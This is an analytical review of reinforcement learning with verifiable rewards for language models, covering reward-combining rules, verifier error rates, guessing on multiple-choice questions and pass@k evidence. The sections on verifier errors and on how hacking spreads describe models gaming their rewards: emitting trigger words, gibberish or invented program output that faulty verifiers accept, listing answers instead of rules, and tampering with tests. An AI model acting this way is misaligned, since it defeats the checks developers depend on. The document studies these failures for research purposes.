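### How much G3PO gained

Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with groups of eight, using the same verifier and PRM for every rule. The average accuracies over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were:

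| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0 |
| GRPO, verifier only | 37.4 |
| GRPO, PRM only | 36.4 |
| GOPO, PRM only | 37.1 |
| Weighted sum, 20% correctness | 36.0 |
| Weighted sum, 50% correctness | 37.5 |
| Weighted sum, 80% correctness | 39.5 |
| GDPO | 37.6 |
| G3PO | 42.1 |

G3PO also beat every other rule in this table on all seven benchmarks. Pronesti and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from giving the verifier strict priority.

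Their own comparison doesn't support that explanation. If PRM scores lie between 0 and 1, the sum with 80% on correctness ranks every group in the same order as G3PO, yet it scored 2.6 points lower. The two rules differ in how they space the answers. In the four-answer example, the gap between the two correct answers is 0.30 with this sum and 1.33 with G3PO, so G3PO gives preference more influence among answers that are all correct or all wrong. Even spacing also limits extreme advantages. GRPO's gradient exceeded twice its median size on 7% of steps, while G3PO's never did. Strict priority for correctness isn't sufficient for the gain, but it may be necessary. Among the rules that combine both scores, GDPO and the sum with 20% on correctness can rank a wrong answer above a right one, and they averaged only 37.6% and 36.0%.

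On medical multiple-choice questions, G3PO averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for GRPO with the verifier alone. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, the averages were 59.5% and 57.7%. Neither comparison included a weighted sum, so they show that the PRM helped but not that G3PO was the best way to use it. The medical G3PO model also did better on open-ended questions, which it had not trained on. Its answers met 48.1% of the weighted expert criteria, as graded by Claude Opus 5, compared with 45.4% for the GRPO model.

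The PRM is still a learned reward that the policy can exploit. To test this, Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long on MATH and compared G3PO with GRPO on the unweighted sum:

| Measure | Unweighted sum, normal → tripled | G3PO, normal → tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.4% → 74.8% | 78.1% → 77.6% |
| Average PRM score | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.77 |
| Tokens per answer | 410 → 981 | 395 → 740 |

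Both models learned to write much longer answers that the PRM scored higher, but accuracy fell by 1.6 points with the sum and by 0.5 with G3PO. The loss may be smaller with G3PO because it rewards an increase in the PRM score only when the increase changes the ranking, while the sum rewards every increase. Pronesti and colleagues instead attribute the smaller loss to the PRM's inability to place a wrong answer above a correct one under G3PO. This can't explain much of the difference, because with scores between 0 and 1, a wrong answer can at most tie with a correct one under the unweighted sum.

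Neither rule can stop this inflation in groups where every answer is correct, because the PRM alone then determines the update. These groups become more common as the model improves. If the model had a 78% success rate on every question, 14% of groups of eight would be all correct. The share would be higher for a mix of easy and hard questions with the same average success rate.

All the mathematics results come from a single seed, so the difference of 1.1 points in lost accuracy could be chance. The lead of 4.7 points over GRPO is more convincing, especially as it appears on every benchmark. All the trained models had 7 billion parameters, and a PRM of 7 or 8 billion might be too weak to judge the reasoning of a larger policy. If the verifier rejects a correct answer, G3PO ranks that answer below every accepted one, however sound its reasoning. With a weighted sum, a high PRM score can partly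 offset the error.

### When the two signals cover different prompts

Correctness-first ranking needs both scores for the same answer, and most chat requests have no answer key. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore used a reward model on chat prompts and a verifier on mathematics problems. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO on one kind of prompt, on both together, and on both in sequence. GPT-4o judged the chat answers:

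| Training | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the MATH500 score by 12.4 points, even though the verifier and the reward model never gave conflicting judgments of an answer. The tasks conflict because they use the same weights. Training on mathematics and then chat left the model worse at mathematics than it was at the start. In the reverse order, the model kept most of the gain in mathematics and also became better at chat.

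Joint training nearly matched training on mathematics alone, and the difference of 1.4 points on MATH500 is about the size of the standard errors. It also gave better chat scores than training on chat alone. Each batch mixed both kinds of prompt, so training on the verifier's rewards would soon counteract an update that helped chat but hurt mathematics.

The sequential runs had the highest chat scores, but this isn't a fair comparison of orders because chat training after mathematics could use 100,000 prompts, while the chat-only model had only 1,000. More surprisingly, mathematics training raised the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score from 62.8 to 71.9 without any chat prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat tests include mathematics and programming questions. That may be part of the reason, but mathematics training raised the original model's score by only 4.2 points.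 They tested only one starting model, so the size of these effects may differ in other models.

*Nemotron-Cascade* fits the same pattern. It trains on preferences first, and its later stages, which train on verifiable answers, rarely lowered the scores reached in earlier stages. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes this partly to overlap between the rewards, since people and verifiers both tend to favor answers with less repetition and fewer errors. It also removed mathematics and competitive programming from the preference stage, because a reward model judges these less reliably than a program does. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the score on the 2025 AIME by 2%. The preference stage still lowered scores on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. So preference training can damage a checkable skill when the two tasks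 have similar prompts.

A hybrid with open-ended pairs and closed-ended questions, such as MBPO, is closest to joint training in this respect. The closed-ended questions can protect the model's accuracy on similar questions if they stay in the batches and still produce a signal. They can't counteract a bad preference label on an image description, because the verifier doesn't check that description.

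Correctness-first ranking can still be useful in such a hybrid. If some stored pairs have prompts with a known answer, the developer can run the verifier on both answers and discard any pair whose chosen answer is wrong. For the closed-ended questions, a reward model can rank the correct sampled answers among themselves and do the same for the incorrect ones, as in the medical experiment with G3PO. This ranking works only if the model writes out its reasoning, since a bare "yes" or option letter leaves the reward model nothing to compare.

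## When the verified reward is wrong

A question is verifiable if some procedure can return a verdict on any answer to it. The verdict may still be wrong, and even a correct verdict on the final answer doesn't establish that the reasoning was correct.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie between 20 and 30, and the answer key is 2. One model finds 23 and 29 and writes "two", but a program that looks for the digit rejects it. Another model counts 21 (which is 3 × 7) and 29, misses 23, writes "2", and earns the full reward. Rewards can also be wrong for formal proofs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, point out that the proof checker Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

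### Right answers by luck

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets another 15% right by luck, so 27% of its rewarded answers are lucky guesses. On yes/no questions the share is 43%, and with ten options it is 13%.

GRPO makes this problem worse than one would expect from the percentages. If the model always correctly answers the questions it knows, all the answers in those groups get the same reward and produce no update. Every rewarded answer that does produce an update is then a guess. The accidental rewards for blind guesses cancel out over many groups, but bad reasoning that beats chance is more harmful. For example, a model that rules out the absurd options and guesses among the rest will get more reward than one that guesses blindly, so training will reinforce the habit.

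Developers disagree about whether to train on multiple-choice questions. Lanchantin and colleagues avoid them, while MBPO relies on them. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists others on both sides. The developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 discard these questions or make them open-ended, whereas AlphaMed, a medical model, learned from them directly and improved. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) even turns open-ended tasks into questions about which of two responses is better, where a blind guess is right half the time.

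Guo and colleagues model the chance that flawed reasoning still ends at the right option as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ the weight of blind guessing, and $s$ the chance that the model prefers the right option for some bad reason. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $s = 0.6$, the result is 43% for four options and 35% for ten. If better wrong options (*distractors*) lower $s$ to 0.2, it falls to 23% with only four.

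Guo and colleagues also used a judge model and human checks to measure how often correct answers had flawed reasoning. These made up 24.1% of sampled answers on questions with two options and 9.5% on questions with ten. On medical questions, improving the distractors lowered the share from 26.0% to 11.0%. Guo and colleagues counted how often the model chose each distractor, then replaced the least chosen with a newly written one if the model chose the new one more often. They repeated this seven times. In 222 of 5,000 questions, at least one proposed distractor meant the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1", so the method needs a check for distractors that are actually correct.

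They then trained two models on the medical questions in several forms. The average accuracies on five medical tests, in percent, were:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| Original multiple choice | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Options removed | 40.8 | 50.5 |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9 | 50.9 |
| Rewritten as open-ended by a model | 40.4 | 50.5 |
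| Multiple choice with improved distractors | 42.6 | 51.9 |

Improving the distractors helped both models more than removing the options, which helped only Llama. But four of the five tests were multiple choice, which favors training in that format. On the fifth, Llama did slightly better when trained on questions without options than on questions with improved distractors.

Guo and colleagues' results give only limited support to their conclusion that strong distractors make even two-option questions effective. On a ten-option test, Llama scored 49.4% after training with the weakest distractor, 52.4% with a random one, 53.2% with the strongest, and 58.6% with all ten options. Weak distractors clearly hurt, but strong ones barely beat random ones. Some of the gap between the strongest distractor and all ten options arises because the ten-option training matches the test format. A developer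 with plenty of open-ended mathematics problems loses little by following Lanchantin and colleagues, while one who has only multiple-choice questions is better off keeping them and improving the distractors.

Another remedy is to penalize visible shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) lowers the reward when a model gives its answer without reasoning or ignores the required structure, two habits seen on medical questions. A model can still avoid the penalty by writing filler that looks like reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only the final answer encourages models to guess a solution and test it rather than admit they can't solve the problem, but it reports no training experiment on this.

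Rewards for questions about images have a similar weakness. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that matching keywords against a reference answer doesn't check whether the answer is based on the image. For example, a model asked whether a cat is on the chair may answer "yes" based on its expectations about cats.

### What error rates do to the signal

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

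$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

If a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate $a$ and rejects right ones at rate $b$, the average 0/1 reward is $a + Jp$, where $p$ is the true success rate and $J = 1-a-b$ is Youden's index, a measure of how well the verifier separates right from wrong. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, raising $p$ by 10 percentage points raises the average reward by 0.07. GRPO removes the constant $a$ when it subtracts the group's mean reward. The same formula describes blind guessing if only knowing the answer counts as success, with $J = 0.75$ for four options and 0.5 for yes/no questions.

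Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this does to GRPO when errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right. The expected advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Training improves the model when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero, and makes the model worse when it is negative. The formula gives these differences:

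| True success rate | No errors | 30% false positives | 30% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.45 | 2.74 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.45 |

Both kinds of error give $J = 0.7$, but on hard questions false positives weaken the signal about twice as much, because the few correct answers are outnumbered by wrong answers marked correct. This fits an experiment on code by Rad and colleagues. With $J = 0.3$, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

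Random errors mostly slow learning, because they cancel out over many answers and the average update still goes in the right direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. When they reversed half, which makes $J$ zero, the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower progress. Developers also stop training at some point, so slower learning often means a worse model. In another study, which used a fixed budget and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

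### How often verifiers err

The error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected vary greatly between kinds of verifier:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

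Rule-based verifiers for mathematics err almost entirely by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular ones against labels from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average. They can fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes. They did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers, and accepted fewer than 60% of the correct answers to general science questions.

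A verifier's settings matter as much as the choice of verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

Software tests tend to err in the other direction, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests.

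Huang and colleagues reduced false negatives by using a small language model to review only the answers that the rules had rejected. This raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3% and lengthened training by about a quarter. A few false negatives therefore do lower test scores, though modestly.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A systematic verifier error depends on some feature of the answer, so the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With error-free rewards, their two models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

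When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled, and the models mostly kept reasoning correctly after a polite opening. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, and the models learned to write a short program and invent its output instead of just adding the word to their usual answers.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how good the answers containing the trigger already are, measured as the average advantage a perfect verifier would give them. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, the average is +1 if the trigger appears only in the right ones and −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to die out.

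The noise formula doesn't predict any of this. The planted verifier never rejected a correct answer, so $J$ could not fall below zero, and by the formula training should at worst have stopped. But the formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, and here the policy could learn to produce the ones that did. Once every answer contains the trigger, all answers in a group get the same reward, so GRPO has no reward signal to correct the habit.

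A low initial error rate doesn't guarantee good training results either. When the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the true value, accuracy stalled. When it accepted inexact answers on only one side of the true value, it made fewer errors at first, but training ended worse, presumably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false negatives did far less damage. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, because they still had to answer correctly to earn the reward.

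Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing collapse required doing it on every second step. In most cases, the trigger remained alongside correct reasoning.

Policies learn to exploit such errors even when nobody planted them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model as a verifier, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 steps of training against this verifier, the policy began to output a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The reward jumped while answer quality, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. Gupta and Joshi describe another case, in which 94% of a policy's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which a judge model accepted.

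Models can also find shortcuts when a deterministic verifier checks too little. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find rules such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often listed each train's direction instead, which satisfied a verifier that checked only the directions. Models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, did not. These models differ in many other ways, but Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier's reward and the true reward also diverged from about step 250 of a training run on the task.

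A developer has to keep checking the verifier during training because the policy changes. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how a common check can mislead. Suppose success requires both a correct answer and the right format, and one verifier judges only the format. The developer measures how often this verifier scores a successful response above a failed one, where chance is 50%. Early on, many failures have bad formatting, so the verifier does well. Later, nearly all failures are well-formatted wrong answers, which even a perfect format verifier can't tell from successes, so the rate falls toward 50%.

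On GSM8K, this measure fell from 92% to 51% as the policy improved, although the verifier still ranked well-formatted correct answers above badly formatted answers more than 99% of the time. Retraining a verifier on the policy's latest answers can then make it worse, because those answers contain almost none of the mistakes it must catch. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each verifier on failures of its own kind and keeping such failures in its training data.

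### Wrong verdicts in stored pairs

When the verifier misgrades a sampled answer in online training, the error affects the updates on one batch, and the verifier then grades other answers. If the wrong grade is used to label a stored preference pair, training repeats the error on every pass through the data.

When a verifier rejects some correct answers, easy questions give the least reliable preference pairs. Suppose the verifier accepts no wrong answers but rejects 14% of correct ones. If the model is right half the time, the verifier rejects 57 of every 100 answers, and 7 of those 57 (12%) are correct. If the model is right 80% of the time, 36% of the rejected answers are correct. DPO then trains the model against these correct answers, mostly because of how they are written.

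For the language-model verifier in the table, at a 50% success rate, only 57% of pairs would contrast a correct chosen answer with a wrong rejected one. Another 6% would be exactly reversed, and the rest would contain two correct or two wrong answers. (These figures assume random errors, and pairs drawn at random from large pools of answers.)

Errors in stored pairs are also easier to contain than errors in a live verifier, because the policy can't search for new ones and a developer can run a better verifier over all the pairs before training. But a wrong answer key is permanent both offline and online, since online training grades every new answer against it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Correcting the keys was the only remedy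 that worked. G3PO doesn't protect against wrong keys, since it relies on the same verdicts.

### Checks that can only refute

Some verifiers are reliable only when they reject an answer. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this before training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Public tests for three sets of programming problems never rejected a correct program, but between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed were wrong. On logic puzzles, a program that checked only format and basic constraints accepted solutions that were wrong 73% to 78% of the time. A language model used to find errors in mathematics was right in at least 95.8% of its rejections, but it caught only 9% to 13% of wrong answers.

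NOPO learns only from the rejected answers. It lowers their probability with a weight that shrinks once an answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. It also multiplies each group's update by the share of answers that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, NOPO pushes down the other 12 at a quarter of full strength. If none pass, it makes no update, because nothing in the group indicates where the probability should go instead.

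At the start of training, NOPO's update is $-s^2\,\bar g_-$, while Dr. GRPO's is $s^2(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$. Here $s$ is again the standard deviation of the group's pass/fail rewards, and $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the accepted and rejected answers. NOPO is therefore Dr. GRPO without the push towards accepted answers, plus a brake on how far it suppresses rejected ones.

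Xu and colleagues report how often Qwen3-4B solved a programming problem at least once in a given number of attempts, in percent:

| Training | CodeContests, 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

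NOPO is clearly better when the model gets many attempts. For a user who sees a single answer, GRPO is clearly better on both sets, even though its training rewarded many wrong programs. NOPO's advantage is also hard to use in the situation Xu and colleagues designed NOPO for, because someone has to find the one correct program among sixteen, and the available tests can't reliably identify it.

The option letter in a multiple-choice question is also a one-sided check of reasoning. A wrong letter shows that something went wrong, but a model can guess the right letter. Learning mainly from wrong answers would avoid rewarding lucky guesses, but Xu and colleagues didn't try this on multiple-choice questions.

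### Gains from random rewards

The noise formula predicts that a model learns nothing from a verifier that accepts answers at random, because $a$ and $b$ then add up to 1. But the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

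*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping. The upper clipping limit restricts increases in the probability of rare tokens but not likely ones, so random updates no longer cancel out and instead strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math already tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a new test the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the Qwen models. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly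 before training and correctly afterwards, which assumes part of its conclusion.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy and provides too little signal for the model to learn from, and it reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. It describes its training data as uncontaminated because none of the data appears in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That doesn't rule out contamination of the test questions, which is the more serious concern.

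The cause of the original gains is still unsettled, but contamination is the best-supported reason to distrust their size. This affects much of the evidence on hybrid training, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Comparing two methods on the same model is safer than measuring gains over the untrained model. A training run with random rewards would show how much of a gain does not depend on the verifier.

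### How hacking spreads, and why verification still helps

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two views of false positives. In one, RLVR tolerates them and any hacking comes from the model's earlier training. In the other, RLVR amplifies hacking that was initially rare. The evidence above supports the first view for random errors, which the policy can't exploit, and the second for shortcuts that the policy sometimes produces and that reliably earn the reward.

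Earlier training also affects whether a model learns to hack its reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Of eight models trained without those solutions, two learned to hack, and the damage was smaller. Removing the solutions that earned their reward by hacking prevented models from inheriting the behavior.

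A wrong reward can affect a model's behavior beyond the task. *Wrong the Same Way* cites a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which reward hacking learned in production training generalized into broader misalignment. The planted "python" error is a smaller-scale parallel, since the models learned a whole way of answering from a reward for one word. A model rewarded for tampering with its tests may likewise learn more than how to pass them. Such tampering requires access to the tests, and when a program just compares an option letter with a stored key, the policy has no tests to alter.

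Hardening the tests can help where the policy does have access. In one set of agent tasks, it cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing legitimate success. For instructions with checkable constraints, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that adds a preference reward model or a language model that checks whether the answer does what the user asked. This makes preferences useful alongside a verifier, but it requires running another model, which the policy may also learn to exploit.

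The strongest argument for verification is that rule-based verifiers rarely accept a wrong final answer, so the easiest way for a policy to increase its reward is usually to be right more often. In Huang and colleagues' training run, the rule-based reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments throughout, while the fine-tuned verifier's reward did not. The reward model that Tao and colleagues used alone on hard-to-check mathematics failed even worse. When a rule fails, a developer can reproduce the error, read the code and fix it, which is much harder with a neural network that has learned to reward a certain opening phrase.

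Models don't always learn to exploit tests that accept some incorrect programs. In one study of short programming problems, these false positives raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points, and they didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

This argument doesn't apply to every model called a verifier. Huang and colleagues found that models that write out their reasoning before judging were easy to fool, while xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, agreed closely with GPT-4o throughout training. For closed-ended questions, they recommend using rules where these recognize most correct answers, and adding a check by a model like xVerify where they don't.

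## What training on correct verdicts improves and what it leaves untouched

Training against a verifier that never makes mistakes should raise the share of questions a model answers correctly. A higher score doesn't show whether the model can now solve problems that were beyond it or more reliably solves problems it could already solve. The score also leaves out anything the verifier doesn't check, such as whether the model admits that it doesn't know an answer.

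### New solutions or more reliable old ones

Researchers try to tell the two kinds of improvement apart with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a question is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that a random selection of $k$ of these answers includes a correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@8 is 77%.

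Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 15.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

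Researchers have concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. The base model also solved almost all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. Sampling the trained model more randomly, until its answers had as much entropy as the base model's, didn't close the gap between the two models. A small KL penalty didn't close it either, and it left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to questions that the base model rarely solves, which benefit most from many attempts.

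Pass@k is of little use for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in sixteen attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed these questions from their visual tests. For the same reason, pass@k can't show whether MBPO's closed-ended questions taught the model anything new.

The main objection to their conclusion also concerns guessing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a base model given many attempts often reaches the right number through bad reasoning. They counted a correct answer only if an 8-billion-parameter model, which checked each solution several times, also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model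 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for up to 1,024 attempts. It showed no improvement on Minerva, and the effect was less apparent on two easier mathematics sets.

They also prove that GRPO favors sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. The argument is the same as for a noisy verifier, with sound reasoning in place of a correct answer. This result doesn't guarantee that flawed reasoning disappears. In their training run, the model learned to answer most easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. GRPO can't fix that reasoning when every answer in a group is correct, because such a group provides no training signal.

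The objection weakens Yue and colleagues' case but doesn't refute it. They read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. They also saw base models catch up on programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes every test. Wen and colleagues' result comes from one pair of models and relies on a judge that may reject terse but sound reasoning.

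### Which errors disappear

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, divides a model's errors according to what would remove them. Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 steps and sampled 16 answers to each MATH-500 problem. The errors, as a percentage of single answers, were:

| Kind of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Less random sampling would remove it | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| A majority vote over 16 answers would remove it | 16.5 | 11.1 |
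| The correct answer appears, but a wrong one is more common | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| None of the 16 answers is correct | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Total | 61.2 | 48.6 |

All of the improvement came from removing errors that a user could have removed without any training, by lowering the randomness and taking a vote among the model's answers. Training made the model's already likely answers more likely, an effect researchers call *sharpening*.

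Fan explains this with an identity. Let $q(a)$ be the share of the model's answers that equal $a$, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer. Then

$$q(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2.$$

The expression in brackets is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well probabilities predict an outcome. The last term grows whenever the model's answers become more alike, whether or not they are correct.

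When a model can't tell certain questions apart, training for single-answer accuracy favors always giving the answer that is most often right. Suppose the usual method gives the right answer to 70% of such questions, and the other 30% contain a subtle condition that changes the answer. A model that always gives the usual answer is right 70% of the time, but it never solves the other questions, however many attempts it gets. If it instead gives the two answers in 70:30 proportion, it is right 58% of the time on a single attempt and almost certain to be right at least once in sixteen.

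On any one question, GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers. If the correct answer has a share of 15% and the most common wrong one 50%, Dr. GRPO gives them average advantages of +0.85 and −0.15. Yet Fan writes that GRPO sharpens the most frequent answer even when it is wrong. This harm comes from training on other questions, where the correct answer is usually the most common one already. Most updates therefore reinforce the model's most common answer, and this effect can carry over to questions where that answer is wrong. The direct evidence for such harm is thin, because the increase from 15.6% to 16.8% amounts to six problems in a single run.

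Fan's remedy, PSPO, lowers each answer's reward by the share of the other answers in the group that agree with it, then restores the standard reward near the end of training. In a simulation, this gave slightly higher accuracy than GRPO and raised pass@16 from 86.6% to 95.8%, but Fan has not yet tested it on a language model. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* tested a cruder remedy on a language model, dividing the advantages of correct answers by ten. The model's pass@256 then stayed level with the base model's, whereas with ordinary GRPO it fell below the base model's on two of three test sets. However, the change sometimes made training unstable.

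Some apparent gains in reasoning come from models finishing their answers within the token limit more often. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing before the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Fan found a similar effect in a small distilled model, whose gain of 1.0 to 5.5 points nearly vanished when the starting model was made to give an answer at the limit.

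Training made the models more reliable where they had enough room to improve. This happened in all sixteen such cases on physics, although the models had trained mainly on mathematics. Solving problems that the untrained model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up. However, all 20 models were trained from models that had already learned long reasoning, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

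### When training does extend ability

Controlled experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it practically couldn't solve before. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the ordinary way of solving the hardest problems didn't fit within the 256-token limit. The base model could hardly solve them even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers worked faster at first but then fell behind reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that made almost no progress on programming tasks for a long time and then suddenly learned to solve them.

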